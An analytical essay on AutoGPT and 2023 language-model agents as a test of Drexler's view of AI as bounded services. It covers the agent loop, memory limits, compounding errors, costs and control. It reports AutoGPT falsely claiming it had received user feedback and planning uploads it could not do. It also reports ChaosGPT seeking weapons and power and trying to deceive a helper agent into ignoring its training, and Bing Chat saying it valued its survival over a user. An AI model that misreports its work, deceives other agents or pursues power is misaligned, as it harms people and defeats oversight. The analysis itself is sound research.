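# AutoGPT and the language-model agents of 2023 as a test of the view that AI models are services

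## What the services reading claims and how AutoGPT could test it

AutoGPT is an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards developed and released at the end of March 2023. It runs a large language model in a loop. The user types in an objective, and the program asks the model (at first OpenAI's GPT-4) what to do next, carries out the answer, saves some notes and asks again. Programmers published many similar programs that spring, and AutoGPT was the best known. These programs drew great attention, partly because they resembled something AI safety researchers had worried about for years, a machine that pursues a goal by itself over a long time, but they mostly failed at long tasks.

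Much of the AI safety literature assumes that advanced AI will be a unified agent, a single system that plans and acts over time to achieve its own persistent goals. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued since the late 2010s that it can instead be a large set of bounded services, with agents as an optional product. The services reading applies his idea to language models. It holds that they are best understood as systems that perform bounded tasks on request and have no lasting goals of their own. AutoGPT looks like a test of this reading because it gives such a model a standing objective. How good a test it is depends on what Drexler had claimed and why the runs failed.

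### What a bare model does and what a wrapper adds

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Ordinary software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces an answer. The model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that developers adjusted during training until the model's predictions fitted a very large body of text. Developers usually train chat models further on human ratings, so that the models give helpful answers instead of merely likely continuations.

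Answering a prompt changes none of those parameters. In any one run, the model can use only its fixed parameters and the text in its context window, which is limited in length. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier messages with each new one. A new conversation starts without that text. Drexler calls this way of working "episodic," meaning that each task is one independent trial, after which the model keeps nothing.

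A wrapper is ordinary program code that works around this limit by prompting the model repeatedly, storing notes and carrying out the actions the model chooses. If the objective is to compare five bicycle pumps and write up a recommendation, the wrapper sends the model a prompt containing the objective, a list of permitted commands such as "search the web" or "write to a file", and an instruction to choose the next command. The model replies with text naming a search. The wrapper runs the search, saves the results and prompts the model again with the objective, the notes so far and the new results. A language model plus a wrapper that supplies an objective, memory and tools is called a wrapped agent.

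Each call in this loop is still episodic. The wrapper provides the persistence by storing the objective in a file and pasting it into every prompt. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define such systems, which they call language agents, in much the same way, as programs that repeatedly call a model to perform various cognitive tasks in pursuit of goals stored in a form people can read. A reader commenting on one of Drexler's essays remarked that GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars to build, while a single developer can write the script that chains its calls together, yet most of the agency comes from the script.

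### Drexler's model of AI services

The general idea predates capable language models and comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that he had circulated in pieces since December 2016. Drexler argued against equating very capable AI with a very capable agent, and proposed starting from what AI systems do for people. He defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program.

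Translation was his favourite example of how a system can have great knowledge and still behave in a bounded way. A translation system takes in one text, puts out another, and is then finished. To translate superbly it might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but optimizing it for quality and efficiency would focus all of that on the text at hand. Such a system has no use for the intermediate aims that worry safety researchers, such as gathering resources or preventing its own shutdown, because these help only a system with goals for the far future.

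Drexler extended the argument to AI research. Building better AI involves jobs like designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and laying out chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Automating these jobs one by one would speed up AI progress without a self-improving agent. A sufficiently complete set of services would include developing new services, and Drexler regarded such a set as general intelligence in every sense that matters to a user. Agents have a place in this picture as "a class of service-providing products", which users can order as they would a translator, but he denied that AI progress requires them.

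In early 2023 Drexler adapted the idea to language models in two essays. *The Open Agency Model* contrasts a unified agent, which combines goals, plans and actions in one possibly secretive system, with an open agency, which divides the work into roles. In an open agency, a person supplies the goal as a prompt, and generative models respond with many different plans, most of which nobody uses. Other models criticise the plans, and people use these critiques to choose among them. Separate task-bound systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, on a budget and a schedule, while monitors report back. Drexler had large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and thought a single agent was adequate for driving a car or playing a board game. He also stressed that the scheme describes roles and leaves open what fills them, so one very capable model could fill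 every role.

The second essay, *Role Architectures* (2023), appeared almost simultaneously with AutoGPT. It dates from late March or the first days of April, since a note at its end refers to a paper on GPT-4 that Microsoft researchers had released "this week", and a commenter elsewhere had linked to the essay by 4 April. In it Drexler generalised the open agency into role architectures, designs in which separate, bounded model calls propose, criticise, select and carry out plans while humans make the choices. Assigning a new role may take only a new prompt. He recommended wrapper software to run such calls in sequence and set a proposer against a critic. Drexler and the makers of AutoGPT thus turned to wrapper software in the same weeks, but he wanted it to divide up the work and bring people in to make choices, while AutoGPT used it to keep the model going.

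### Four claims

The services reading bundles together several claims that can fail separately.

The model claim is that a trained language model has no persistent goals of its own. Drexler argues for this in *Role Architectures* from how models are trained. Training adjusts the parameters to make the next token more predictable, given the tokens before it. It never rewards the model for bringing about a situation in the world, or even for steering toward text that is easier to predict. He concluded that "the models themselves have no preference for different states of the world." This infers what a trained network contains from how it was trained, and the inference could be wrong. Drexler also noted that further training on human ratings could create strong and possibly perverse preferences. GPT-4 as customers used it had been through that further training, so the model claim is strongest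 for raw models, which AutoGPT did not run on.

The design claim is that people choose to add agency to AI models from outside, and that systems with bounded roles can do the same work. In the preface to the 2019 report, Drexler described AI as a growing set of capabilities "in which agency is optional". The strongest support for the second half of the claim is a remark in *Role Architectures* that "proposing long-term plans can be a short-term episodic task." A model can write a ten-year plan for building a factory without wanting the factory built or remembering what happened the day before. If that is right, the systems that write and execute the long-range plans for an ambitious project can each have a short job.

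The demand claim is that users and firms will have little reason to prefer open-ended agents to bounded services. Drexler wrote in 2019, "Practical incentives for developing AGI [artificial general intelligence] agents appear surprisingly weak." He argued that people value AI for concrete results, which services can deliver. He conceded that the need for speed would push people to hand over what he called tactical decisions, as in missile guidance or high-frequency trading. But he expected senior decision makers to keep their authority over strategy, where decisions are slower and the stakes are higher. A system good enough to make an excellent decision could also offer a menu of excellent options, and even a hurried executive could pick one on instinct. The claim is narrower than it may sound, because he also wrote in the same report that "people will want AI systems that plan and act in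 the world."

On control, the services reading claims that systems built from bounded calls stay readable and correctable. *The Open Agency Model* says that plan descriptions in an open agency are "externalized and interpretable", since one component has to pass the plan to the next in a usable form. The 2019 report adds that developers can limit what information a component receives, reset it to a saved state after each task, and test it separately. A reader of *Role Architectures* objected that AI systems talking to each other in English would begin to use meanings that a human reader could not see, and that more training would make this worse. Drexler agreed that English wording guarantees nothing and that relying on it would be unwise. He replied that the systems' internal messages matter less than the plan, which must end in concrete actions, and that evaluators can reject any plan whose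 explanation does not stand up to scrutiny. This is a weaker claim than full readability, and it depends on good evaluators.

AutoGPT's notes and commands are plain text, which fits the control claim. It poses a much stronger challenge to the design and demand claims, and a critic had already identified a weakness in both.

### Ngo's doubt

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler several times, accepted much of the picture. He thought it likely that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he objected that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure that it is safe on its own, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

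He expected combining services to go badly for several reasons. Many tasks are hard to divide. While writing his comments, for example, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations, reading and general knowledge and revised as he wrote, and he could not see how separate services would share it. People who design the roles by hand also have to understand them, whereas end-to-end training finds divisions of labour that no person would have thought of, and systems trained this way were already beating hand-designed ones on simple tasks. Finally, if many services need the same underlying faculties, merging them is more efficient.

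Ngo also doubted that people would stay in charge, because a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, only adds delay. If a company removes the executive, connects the services and gives the combined system an aim like maximising shareholder value, the system behaves much like the agent that Drexler considered optional. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and rated it above other threats. They still disagreed about how strong the pressure to build such systems would be, which is a question about economics and engineering more than about the nature of AI.

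Language models change the first half of this dispute. Ngo pictured many separately trained services that would have to share an understanding of the world, whereas GPT-4 is one model that can fill every role with the same understanding. He was right about faculties, since the efficient approach was to build one general system, but that system came without the agent he expected. The second half of his argument holds up better. A loop of bounded GPT-4 calls still has to work as a competent whole, and AutoGPT's users found out in practice whether it does.

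### What Drexler had already granted

AutoGPT turned a language model into an agent with a modest amount of code, within weeks of GPT-4's release. Its existence alone does not refute the services reading, because Drexler had said that this could happen. *Role Architectures* describes the agents that models simulate as typically transient and without memory beyond the context window, but adds that these limits "can readily be broken" by giving the system long-term memory.

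Drexler also warned that language models can play any character their training text depicts, and that by playing an agent they effectively become one. The character might be a helpful expert, or it might be deceptive and hungry for power. He judged current models the best case for capability without built-in goals, but the worst case for how easily a prompt can draw out terrible goals, because their training text includes many stories in which an AI tries to conquer or exterminate humanity. A footnote in the same essay comes close to describing the wrapped agents then appearing. In a scenario he labelled hypothetical, with evident irony, companies deploy models that can read the internet, people store the outputs at addresses the models can read, someone automates the prompting, and others encourage the system to behave badly. He added that open-source software for combining models with memory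 and tools was already spreading.

In the 2019 report, Drexler also conceded that AGI agents would probably come into being "unless actively prevented", because so many people wanted to build them, and that services would make them easier to build. He saw no clear line between a safe service and an unsafe agent. He thought it was an especially difficult problem that people might build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as "money-maximizers".

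These concessions make the services view hard to refute with examples of agents, dangerous agents or the rapid spread of tools to build them. AutoGPT's existence shows that wrapping a model is easy, as Drexler himself had said, and that people wanted to try it. Their interest counts a little against the demand claim, but only a little, because he had predicted in 2019 that scientific curiosity and an old dream would lead people to build agents. He had located the weak incentives elsewhere, in commercial and military competition. Enthusiasts downloading a free program are evidence of curiosity, so a better test of demand is whether firms go on paying for open-ended agents when a bounded service would do the same job.

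Stronger evidence against the services reading would differ for each claim. A model that pursued the same unrequested goal across separate conversations, with no wrapper carrying the goal between them, would count against the model claim. The design claim would be weaker if single agents clearly and repeatedly beat role architectures built on the same model, at tasks large enough for the roles to matter. A system whose plans and logs looked innocent to careful reviewers while it did something else would count against the control claim. AutoGPT's release in March 2023 does not by itself provide any of this evidence, and some of it would require far more capable systems.

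### Three explanations of the failures

AutoGPT's failures are a different kind of evidence from its existence. Drexler held that language models lack goals of their own but can readily enact agents. A wrapped agent that worked well would have been consistent with both claims, so his view does not imply that models make poor agents because they lack goals. Whether the failures support his view depends on their cause, and there are three main candidates.

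The missing-agency explanation is that language models lack something that goal pursuit requires. It is not obvious what, because the wrapper already restates the objective at every step. Candidates include the ability to judge whether the work is making progress, or to drop an approach that has stopped working. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, an essay from April 2023, likens the bare model to a person with superb automatic language processing but no goal-directed agency, executive function or memory for events. It argues that wrappers such as AutoGPT had added all three in a limited form that would improve. On that account, the model does lack something, but outside code can supply it, which agrees with the first half of the design claim.

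If the capability explanation is right, the models of 2023 made too many errors per step. If a task takes *n* steps, each step goes right with probability *p*, and any uncorrected error ruins the whole task, the chance of success is *p*ⁿ. A fifty-step task then succeeds about 8 per cent of the time at 95 per cent reliability per step, and about 60 per cent of the time at 99 per cent. A system that fails at most long tasks may therefore need only a modest improvement in reliability, and no new faculty, to become useful. The assumption that errors are independent and fatal is crude, because a good agent corrects some of its mistakes and a bad agent's mistakes can lead to more.

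The wrapper explanation is that the agents failed because the code around the model was crude. It may have saved the wrong notes, retrieved irrelevant ones, offered badly designed tools or cut off output that the next step needed. This explanation has the most immediate practical consequence. If better code alone could fix the agents, any competent programmer could do it cheaply, and Drexler's worry about irresponsible builders would immediately be urgent. If only better models could fix them, the pace of improvement would depend on the few companies able to train such models.

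The way to separate the three is to change one part at a time and see what improves.

| If the main cause was | Stronger model, same wrapper | Same model, better wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Missing agency | Better individual steps, but long runs still drift | Little gain, unless the new code supplies the missing faculty |
| Capability | Large gain, growing with the length of the task | Small gain |
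| Wrapper | Small gain | Large gain |

Real comparisons are messier than this. A wrapper that suits one model may hamper another, so holding the code fixed does not treat both models equally. Changing the model raises a worse problem, because developers can train a new one specifically on long tasks with tools. Such a model may have gained both accuracy and whatever earlier models lacked according to the missing-agency explanation. If it succeeds in AutoGPT's old loop, that would weaken the wrapper explanation but leave the other two possible. The best evidence for capability alone would be steady gains from models that improved in general, without special training as agents.

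Records of individual runs can provide evidence that the comparison cannot. Wrappers save their prompts and replies as text, so a person can look for the point where a run went wrong. A misread web page or a faulty line of code suggests that the model lacked capability. If the model chose sensibly and the program then lost the result, the fault was in the wrapper. The evidence would favour missing agency if each step was reasonable and every prompt included the objective, but the run still made no progress toward it.

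## AutoGPT: how the loop worked and why its runs failed

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. He published it under the name Significant Gravitas on the code-sharing site GitHub. The introductory page of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* described a program that could "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". In the page's list of limitations, the developers called the program an experiment, warned that it was expensive to run, and doubted that it would do well in complex business settings. They asked users to share their results if it did.

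AutoGPT spread very fast. Xiao's *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (2023) reported on 13 April that the project had collected 44,000 stars, GitHub's bookmarks, in seven days. Some weeks later it had more stars than the Python programming language, according to Chen's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, a post for the venture-capital firm Sequoia. ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023) attributed the appeal to convenience, since a single request to AutoGPT could replace a long series of ChatGPT prompts.

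Many of the success stories were hard to check. Joshua Browder, the chief executive of the consumer-rights app DoNotPay, said he had given AutoGPT access to his bank account, financial statements and email. Among other things, it had apparently negotiated a $100 credit and a 20 per cent discount from the cable company Comcast over live chat. New Atlas' *The insane promise* suggested that DoNotPay had done most of the work.

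Journalists who ran the program were less impressed. Will Knight of Wired set it to find a public figure's email address and judged it far from foolproof. Avram Piltch, who spent a couple of weeks with AutoGPT and a similar program for Tom's Hardware, could not find one practical use that either did well. In his most successful session, he asked AutoGPT to build a three-page website for an imaginary design company. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, it had produced three poorly designed pages with invented text. Piltch had specified that the company collected no user data, but the privacy policy listed the kinds of personal data it might collect.

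### One cycle of the loop

Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and code, hosts copies of the program from that spring, so readers can follow a cycle line by line. Before the first cycle, the program asks the user to name the agent, describe its role briefly, and give it up to five goals. Corin (2023) noted in his log of a run, in *Auto-GPT*, that the program saves these in a settings file.

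For the bicycle-pump task, an example of market research, a user might name the agent PumpGPT and give it the role of comparing pumps for a shop. The goals could be to find five floor pumps on sale, record the price, weight and maximum pressure of each, write a recommendation to a file, and stop. Piltch included a goal like the last one in his website run because he was not sure that the program would end otherwise.

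The wrapper inserts the name, role and goals into a long template, which Weng (2023) reproduces in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*. The template instructs the model to make its decisions without help from the user, and to save important information to files immediately because its short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words. It then lists twenty commands. The model can search Google, ask a question about a web page, read and write files, run Python code, start further GPT agents and give them tasks, post a tweet, do nothing, or declare the task complete. General advice follows, including an instruction to "constructively self-criticize your big-picture behavior constantly".

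The template also requires the model to reply in JSON, a plain-text format that labels every value so that ordinary code can pick out the parts. Part of the reply holds what the template calls thoughts: the idea itself, the reasoning behind it, a bulleted long-term plan, a self-criticism and a summary for the user. The rest names one command and its arguments.

GPT-4 did not necessarily write these replies, although AutoGPT's developers advertised it as a GPT-4 program. The settings code on Hugging Face defines a "fast" model, by default the older and weaker GPT-3.5, and a "smart" model, by default GPT-4. The main loop calls the fast one, and a programmer wrote beside that line that it should become adjustable. Users could change the default, but only beta testers could then use GPT-4 in outside programs, according to Creative Collaboration's *Hype grows over “autonomous” AI agents that loop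 GPT-4 outputs* (2023). Many of the failures that people attributed to GPT-4 that spring were therefore probably failures of GPT-3.5, which makes them weaker evidence about what the best models of the time could do.

When the reply arrives, the wrapper tries to read it as JSON and repairs it if necessary. Weng observed that much of AutoGPT's code only handles formats, because models often make formatting errors. If a reply is too garbled to repair, this version of the loop mistakenly keeps the previous cycle's command and offers it again, or runs it if nobody is checking. This flaw may have caused some of the repetition that users saw, although no one seems to have counted how much.

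Next, the program prints the proposed command and waits for the user. Typing "y" approves the command, "y -10" approves ten commands in advance, and "n" ends the program. The program sends any other text to the model as feedback, in place of the command's result. A user who approved one step at a time could therefore correct the agent at every step, though Piltch complained that agents like AutoGPT neither ask follow-up questions nor let the user adjust them midway. He was right about the questions, because the template includes an instruction not to seek help.

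In "continuous" mode, the program runs each command without waiting for approval, either indefinitely or up to a limit the user sets. Significant Gravitas advised against this mode, warning that the program might run forever or do things the user would never have authorised. One user chose it anyway and gave the program a destructive goal, in the run known as ChaosGPT.

After a command ran, the wrapper added the result to the message history. It also saved the model's whole reply, the result and any feedback as one entry in long-term memory. Zilliz's *Auto GPT Explained* describes the default memory as a JSON file on the user's computer, in which each entry consists of a block of text and its embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Users could instead connect a vector database, a program built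 to search large collections of embeddings, such as Pinecone or Weaviate. In either case the memory did not usually carry over to the next run, because AutoGPT wiped it at every start unless the user had set up one particular database to keep it.

### What the next prompt leaves out

The second cycle begins with a new prompt, and the model's only information about the first cycle is what the wrapper puts there. In Hugging Face's copy of *chat.py*, the file that builds the prompt, the prompt starts with the template and the date. The code then compares the last nine messages with the stored entries and adds up to ten of the most similar ones, introduced as "events from your past". The most recent messages follow, and then a request to choose the next command. According to a comment in the main loop, the request comes last because the material between the template and the request might distract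 the model from picking a next step.

There was little space for any of this. The code reserves 1,000 tokens for the reply, and GPT-3.5 had a context window of about 4,000, which leaves about 3,000 for the prompt. The wrapper drops recalled memories until they and the template fit into 2,500 tokens. If they use all 2,500, the recent history is left with about 500 tokens, or fewer than 400 words. The wrapper fills this space from the newest message backwards and stops at the first message that does not fit. If the latest message is too long, as the contents of a large file can be, the prompt contains no recent messages.

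Searching memory by similarity also favors entries about whatever the agent has just been doing, because those best match the last nine messages. If the agent has spent several cycles on fruitless searches, it will mostly recall other searches, when the entry it needs may be a short note from much earlier saying that it has already saved the answer to a file. Chen suggested ranking memories by recency and importance as well as relevance, as "Generative Agents", a Stanford paper about a simulated town of AI characters, had done earlier that spring.

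### A market-research run that goes wrong

The PumpGPT run below is invented, but its faults are ones that users reported or that follow from the code.

PumpGPT's first three cycles are steps a person might have taken. In the first, the model decides to search Google for the best floor pumps, which is a normal opening. In Corin's real run, whose goals concerned financial markets, the first thought was that the agent needed to know the current state of the market and should start with a Google search. In the second cycle, PumpGPT opens a review page and gets back the names and prices of three pumps, and in the third it writes them to a file called pumps.txt.

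In the fourth cycle, PumpGPT looks for the pumps' weights on a manufacturer's website, but the site refuses the request and the wrapper returns an error code. Chen described agents being blocked in the same way when they tried to open a Twitter post without logging in, because they did not infer that logging in might change the response. A human researcher would look for the weights in an online shop. PumpGPT goes back to Google, tries a few variations of its search, and opens two more review pages that give prices but no weights.

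By the tenth cycle, the step that created pumps.txt has dropped out of the recent history, and the recalled memories are all about searches. The prompt contains the goals and several pump searches but no mention of the file. The model therefore searches for the best floor pumps, as someone new to the job sensibly would. It may well save the results as pumps.txt again, and if it uses the command for writing a file instead of the one for adding to a file, the new list replaces the old one. Xiao cited users who had left AutoGPT running all night and found it still in a loop.

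The plan also grows as the run continues. PumpGPT might add a step to gather input from cyclists for its recommendation, although it has no way to reach any. While writing a Windows tutorial in the Tom's Hardware test, AutoGPT similarly added a step to try the text on a sample group of users. Piltch approved the step to see what would happen. About ten seconds later, AutoGPT produced a message that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", but the text had barely changed. During the website run, it generated a step to upload the pages to a server, which it had no means of doing, and then a step to review its successes with the transfer.

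The way AutoGPT stored its notes probably made such errors worse. Each memory entry contained the model's full reply, including its plans and claims, and the wrapper later presented it as a past event. A later call would have had trouble telling a planned upload from one that had happened. These errors also matter for the control claim, because a user who trusted the thoughts on the screen would have believed that a group of readers had tested the tutorial. The line showing the command was more reliable, because the program printed the command it was about to run.

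In continuous mode without a limit, PumpGPT stops by itself only when the model chooses the command that declares the task complete. As sudoapps pointed out, the model does this when it judges that it has achieved its goal. The wrapper doesn't check whether the file lists five pumps with three facts about each. The model could stop early with invented weights, or it could keep finding things to improve, which the instruction to constantly criticise itself encourages.

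Each of the three explanations accounts for part of this run. The lost file and the repeated search are mostly the wrapper's fault. Chen thought that loops should be easy to detect, and a programmer could also have kept a list of saved files in every prompt. The imaginary cyclists look more like a weakness of the model, which was given a list of its commands and still proposed something that none of them could do. Chen's own example is an agent that was planning a birthday party for the user's daughter and tried to read a nonexistent file of her preferences. He suggested better error handling and a smaller set of commands, but concluded that agents would not be truly autonomous without better models.

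AutoGPT's failure to stop is the best evidence that it lacked agency, since pursuing a goal includes recognizing whether the work is done. But the evidence is weak, because a model given only a few hundred words of recent history would struggle to assess its progress even with excellent judgement.

Some of the trouble came from choices Richards and his contributors made. Piltch blamed much of the bad output on failures like AutoGPT not asking what his imaginary company did, but the template had instructed the model not to ask. Models of that generation could ask useful questions if the wrapper allowed it. GPT-Engineer, a program from the same period that writes software from a description, instructed its model to ask clarifying questions before it began. In a sample exchange that Weng reproduces, the model asked about the levels and characters of a video game.

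### How errors add up

Long runs would have been difficult even with a better wrapper, because small errors compound. The table shows *p*ⁿ, the formula introduced with the capability explanation, for several levels of reliability.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 |
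| 95% | 60% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 |

The last column is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a fifth makes the manageable task about five times as long. At 95 per cent, an agent will usually complete a ten-step task and almost always fail at a fifty-step one. This fits what users saw, since AutoGPT's individual steps often looked sensible while the whole run failed. But nobody had measured its success rate per step, so this shows only that the capability explanation is plausible.

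These figures don't account for agents repairing their own mistakes. If an agent with 95 per cent reliability notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 2.5 per cent, and its chance of completing fifty steps rises from 8 to 28 per cent. If it repairs four out of five, the rate falls to 1 per cent and the chance rises to 61 per cent. The 2023 agents were weak at recovering from mistakes. Weng listed difficulty in changing plans after an unexpected error among their main limitations, and contrasted them with people, who learn from trial and error.

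The formula also treats errors as independent, but a false claim in AutoGPT's notes could cause errors in several later steps, so the chance of success per step probably fell as a run went on. If so, the formula overestimates how often long runs succeeded.

After the hype had passed, compounding errors remained a concern for people who built agents. In a 2025 essay on Readwise, a developer who had put more than twelve agents into production made this the first of his three "hard truths" about them. His own agents were in daily use and saved hours of manual work, so he was not sceptical of agents in general.

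### What a run cost

Xiao calculated the cost of running AutoGPT with GPT-4 at every step. For the version with an 8,000-token context window, OpenAI charged $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens and $0.06 per thousand reply tokens. If each step fills the window, with 80 per cent of it prompt, the prompt costs $0.192 and the reply $0.096, for a total of $0.288. Xiao estimated that a small task takes about fifty steps, which would cost $14.40.

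This is an upper estimate. The early code kept the prompt and reply to about half that length. At GPT-4's prices, a step with 3,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of reply cost 15 cents, so fifty steps cost $7.50. Most users paid far less, presumably because their runs used GPT-3.5. *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, in The New Atlantis, describes trying to get a restaurant table in Lyon, France, and reports that a couple of hours of testing cost less than 20 cents.

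Failed runs raise the cost of each success. An agent that completes 8 per cent of its fifty-step runs needs about thirteen attempts per success, which cost about $187 at Xiao's price, plus a person's time to check the results. At a 61 per cent completion rate, each success costs about $24. Cost was therefore partly a reliability problem, and better models would reduce it even if token prices did not fall.

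Xiao also objected that AutoGPT could not save a successful sequence of steps and reuse it with different inputs, as programmers normally do once they have worked out a method. This objection would apply even to a perfectly reliable agent. If AutoGPT spent $14.40 finding a good Christmas recipe, a user who then wanted one for Thanksgiving would have to pay $14.40 again.

### From open goals to fixed workflows

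The project dropped its vector databases within about two months. Shorten and Hwang (2023), in *Giving Auto-GPT Long-Term Memory with Weaviate*, explained in April how to connect one, and by 5 June they had added a note that AutoGPT had removed support while the developers reorganised the code. The removal was supposed to be temporary, but AutoGPT's documentation later listed four databases, including Weaviate, as removed because changes to the memory system had made them incompatible, and left their return open to discussion.

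Xiao had argued in April that the databases were unnecessary. Fifty steps produce about fifty entries, and an ordinary program could search even ten thousand in less than a second, whereas a call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. A faster database could not help with AutoGPT's memory problem, which was deciding which few entries belonged in the next prompt.

Investors remained interested, and Significant Gravitas raised $12 million in October 2023. This is weak evidence that customers wanted open-ended agents, because investors were betting that customers would pay in the future.

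The company then changed the product. On the newer AutoGPT Platform, according to its introduction, "You build your agent by connecting blocks, where each block performs a single action." Users can also pick a ready-made agent from a library and monitor how their agents perform. In its documentation, the company now calls the original program AutoGPT Classic. It still uses the word "agent" for what users build, but a chain of steps that a person has laid out in advance is closer to what Drexler meant by a service.

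This change gives the demand claim some support. The developers best known for open-ended agents had money, publicity and many users, and they moved to a product in which users decide the steps. The new product also addresses Xiao's objection about the recipes, since a user can run a saved workflow again with another holiday. For tasks that recur in much the same form, a fixed workflow would be cheaper and more predictable than an agent that plans from scratch, even if the agent never made a mistake.

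The platform also limits models more than Drexler proposed. In his role architectures, models write the plans and people choose among them, whereas AutoGPT's users plan the steps themselves by arranging blocks. The company's choice is therefore evidence that bounded steps were easier to sell than open-ended runs, but it does not test whether Drexler's proposers and critics would have worked.

It is also only one company's decision, made after an open-ended product had performed badly. The first reaction in April 2023 suggests that many people wanted to hand over a whole goal and come back to a finished result. They may have given up on AutoGPT because it could not deliver one, in which case demand for open-ended agents would return as models improved. Testing the demand claim would require giving customers a choice between a fixed workflow and an open-ended agent that usually finished its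 work, and AutoGPT was never that reliable.

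## ChaosGPT: a harmful goal supplied by the user

On 5 April 2023, six days after AutoGPT's release, an anonymous user published a YouTube video of the program trying to destroy humanity. The user called the agent ChaosGPT. The video ran for about 25 minutes and drew more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme. In the video's description, the user identified the agent as a modified AutoGPT that called OpenAI's models, but did not explain the modifications.

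The user filled in the same form as everyone else, and entered a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" as the agent's role, as The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported. The five goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. Each had a sentence of explanation, which someone copied into *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. One explanation was that humanity threatened the AI's survival, and another was that the AI enjoyed creating chaos, so the user supplied motives as well as aims. The user also switched on continuous mode, which removed the approval step.

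### What the program did

In the first cycle, which Futurism quoted, the model wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available so that it could plan how to use them. Its plan was to search Google for them, write an article on the results, and then include the weapons in its long-term planning. In its self-criticism, it wrote that it would need help from other GPT agents. Writing an article does nothing to destroy humanity, but people often ask language models to write articles.

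The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the model next chose to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. It later concluded that it needed more power before it could get such a weapon, and that manipulating people was the best way to gain power.

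ChaosGPT planned to manipulate people within the law, probably because AutoGPT's standard template told every agent to pursue simple strategies "with no legal complications". If the user had left that line in place, ChaosGPT was following both the user's instruction to destroy humanity and the template's instruction to avoid legal trouble.

The program also started a helper agent, running on GPT-3.5, to research deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT then output a plan to deceive the helper and instructed it to ignore its programming. The helper still refused, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

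When Vice wrote about the project, ChaosGPT had posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers. One described the Tsar Bomba and asked what would happen if ChaosGPT got hold of one. The other called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and promised to eliminate them. Publicity brought the tweets a few hundred likes, and on 9 April the account began trying to recruit internet personalities. A poster in the forum thread later said that Twitter had banned the account. The video ended with the program no closer to any of its goals.

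### Where the goal was

As the model claim predicts, ChaosGPT's goals were in the prompt, and creating it required no retraining. If the user had typed in the bicycle-pump goals instead, the same model would have searched for bicycle pumps.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws a similar distinction. It describes ChaosGPT as misbehaving for "exogenous" reasons, because the trouble began with the user, and contrasts it with "endogenous" cases that arise mainly within the system, such as Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. An engineering student who had tweeted about getting around Bing Chat's rules asked it about himself. It called him a threat and said it would probably choose its own survival over his, although he had not asked it to value its survival.

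However, ChaosGPT only weakly supports the model claim. It shows that a model will adopt a goal from its prompt, which most people on both sides of the debate already accepted. A model with a goal of its own might have produced the same tweets. Testing for such a goal would require looking for aims that nobody had typed in, and ChaosGPT's prompt contained so many aims that any others would have been hard to detect.

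For the same reason, the run is poor evidence about whether an agent with a harmless-sounding goal would seek power as a means to it, as safety researchers fear. Vice contrasted ChaosGPT with the standard example of such an agent, an AI that wipes out humanity while making paperclips. ChaosGPT's list of goals already included dominance and immortality. The model could have taken the aim of gaining power directly from that list, although its move from seeking a bomb to seeking power looks like seeking power as a means.

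Grady Booch, a software engineer, took a stronger view than the model claim. Firstpost reported his opinion that chatbots cannot have true intentions and that people project their own ideas and feelings onto them. He may be right, but it matters little for safety, because if the wrapper had been able to carry out the plan, the results would have been the same whether or not anything in the system intended them.

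### Dispositions from training

The helper's refusal, which the user did not write, most likely came from the further training on human ratings. Developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the chat model so that its replies score better. Polite refusals to help with mass killing score well. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the parameters, so it is present in every conversation without a wrapper having to supply it.

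A trained model therefore does bring something lasting to each call, and the model claim has to leave room for that. It can do so by distinguishing a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of text, from a goal, which directs a series of actions toward an outcome. A system with a goal tries another route when the first is blocked. ChaosGPT as a whole behaved somewhat like this, since it tried deception after the helper refused and searching after the deception failed. The helper refused but did not try to stop ChaosGPT or warn anyone. This proves little, because it could only answer messages and had no way to do either.

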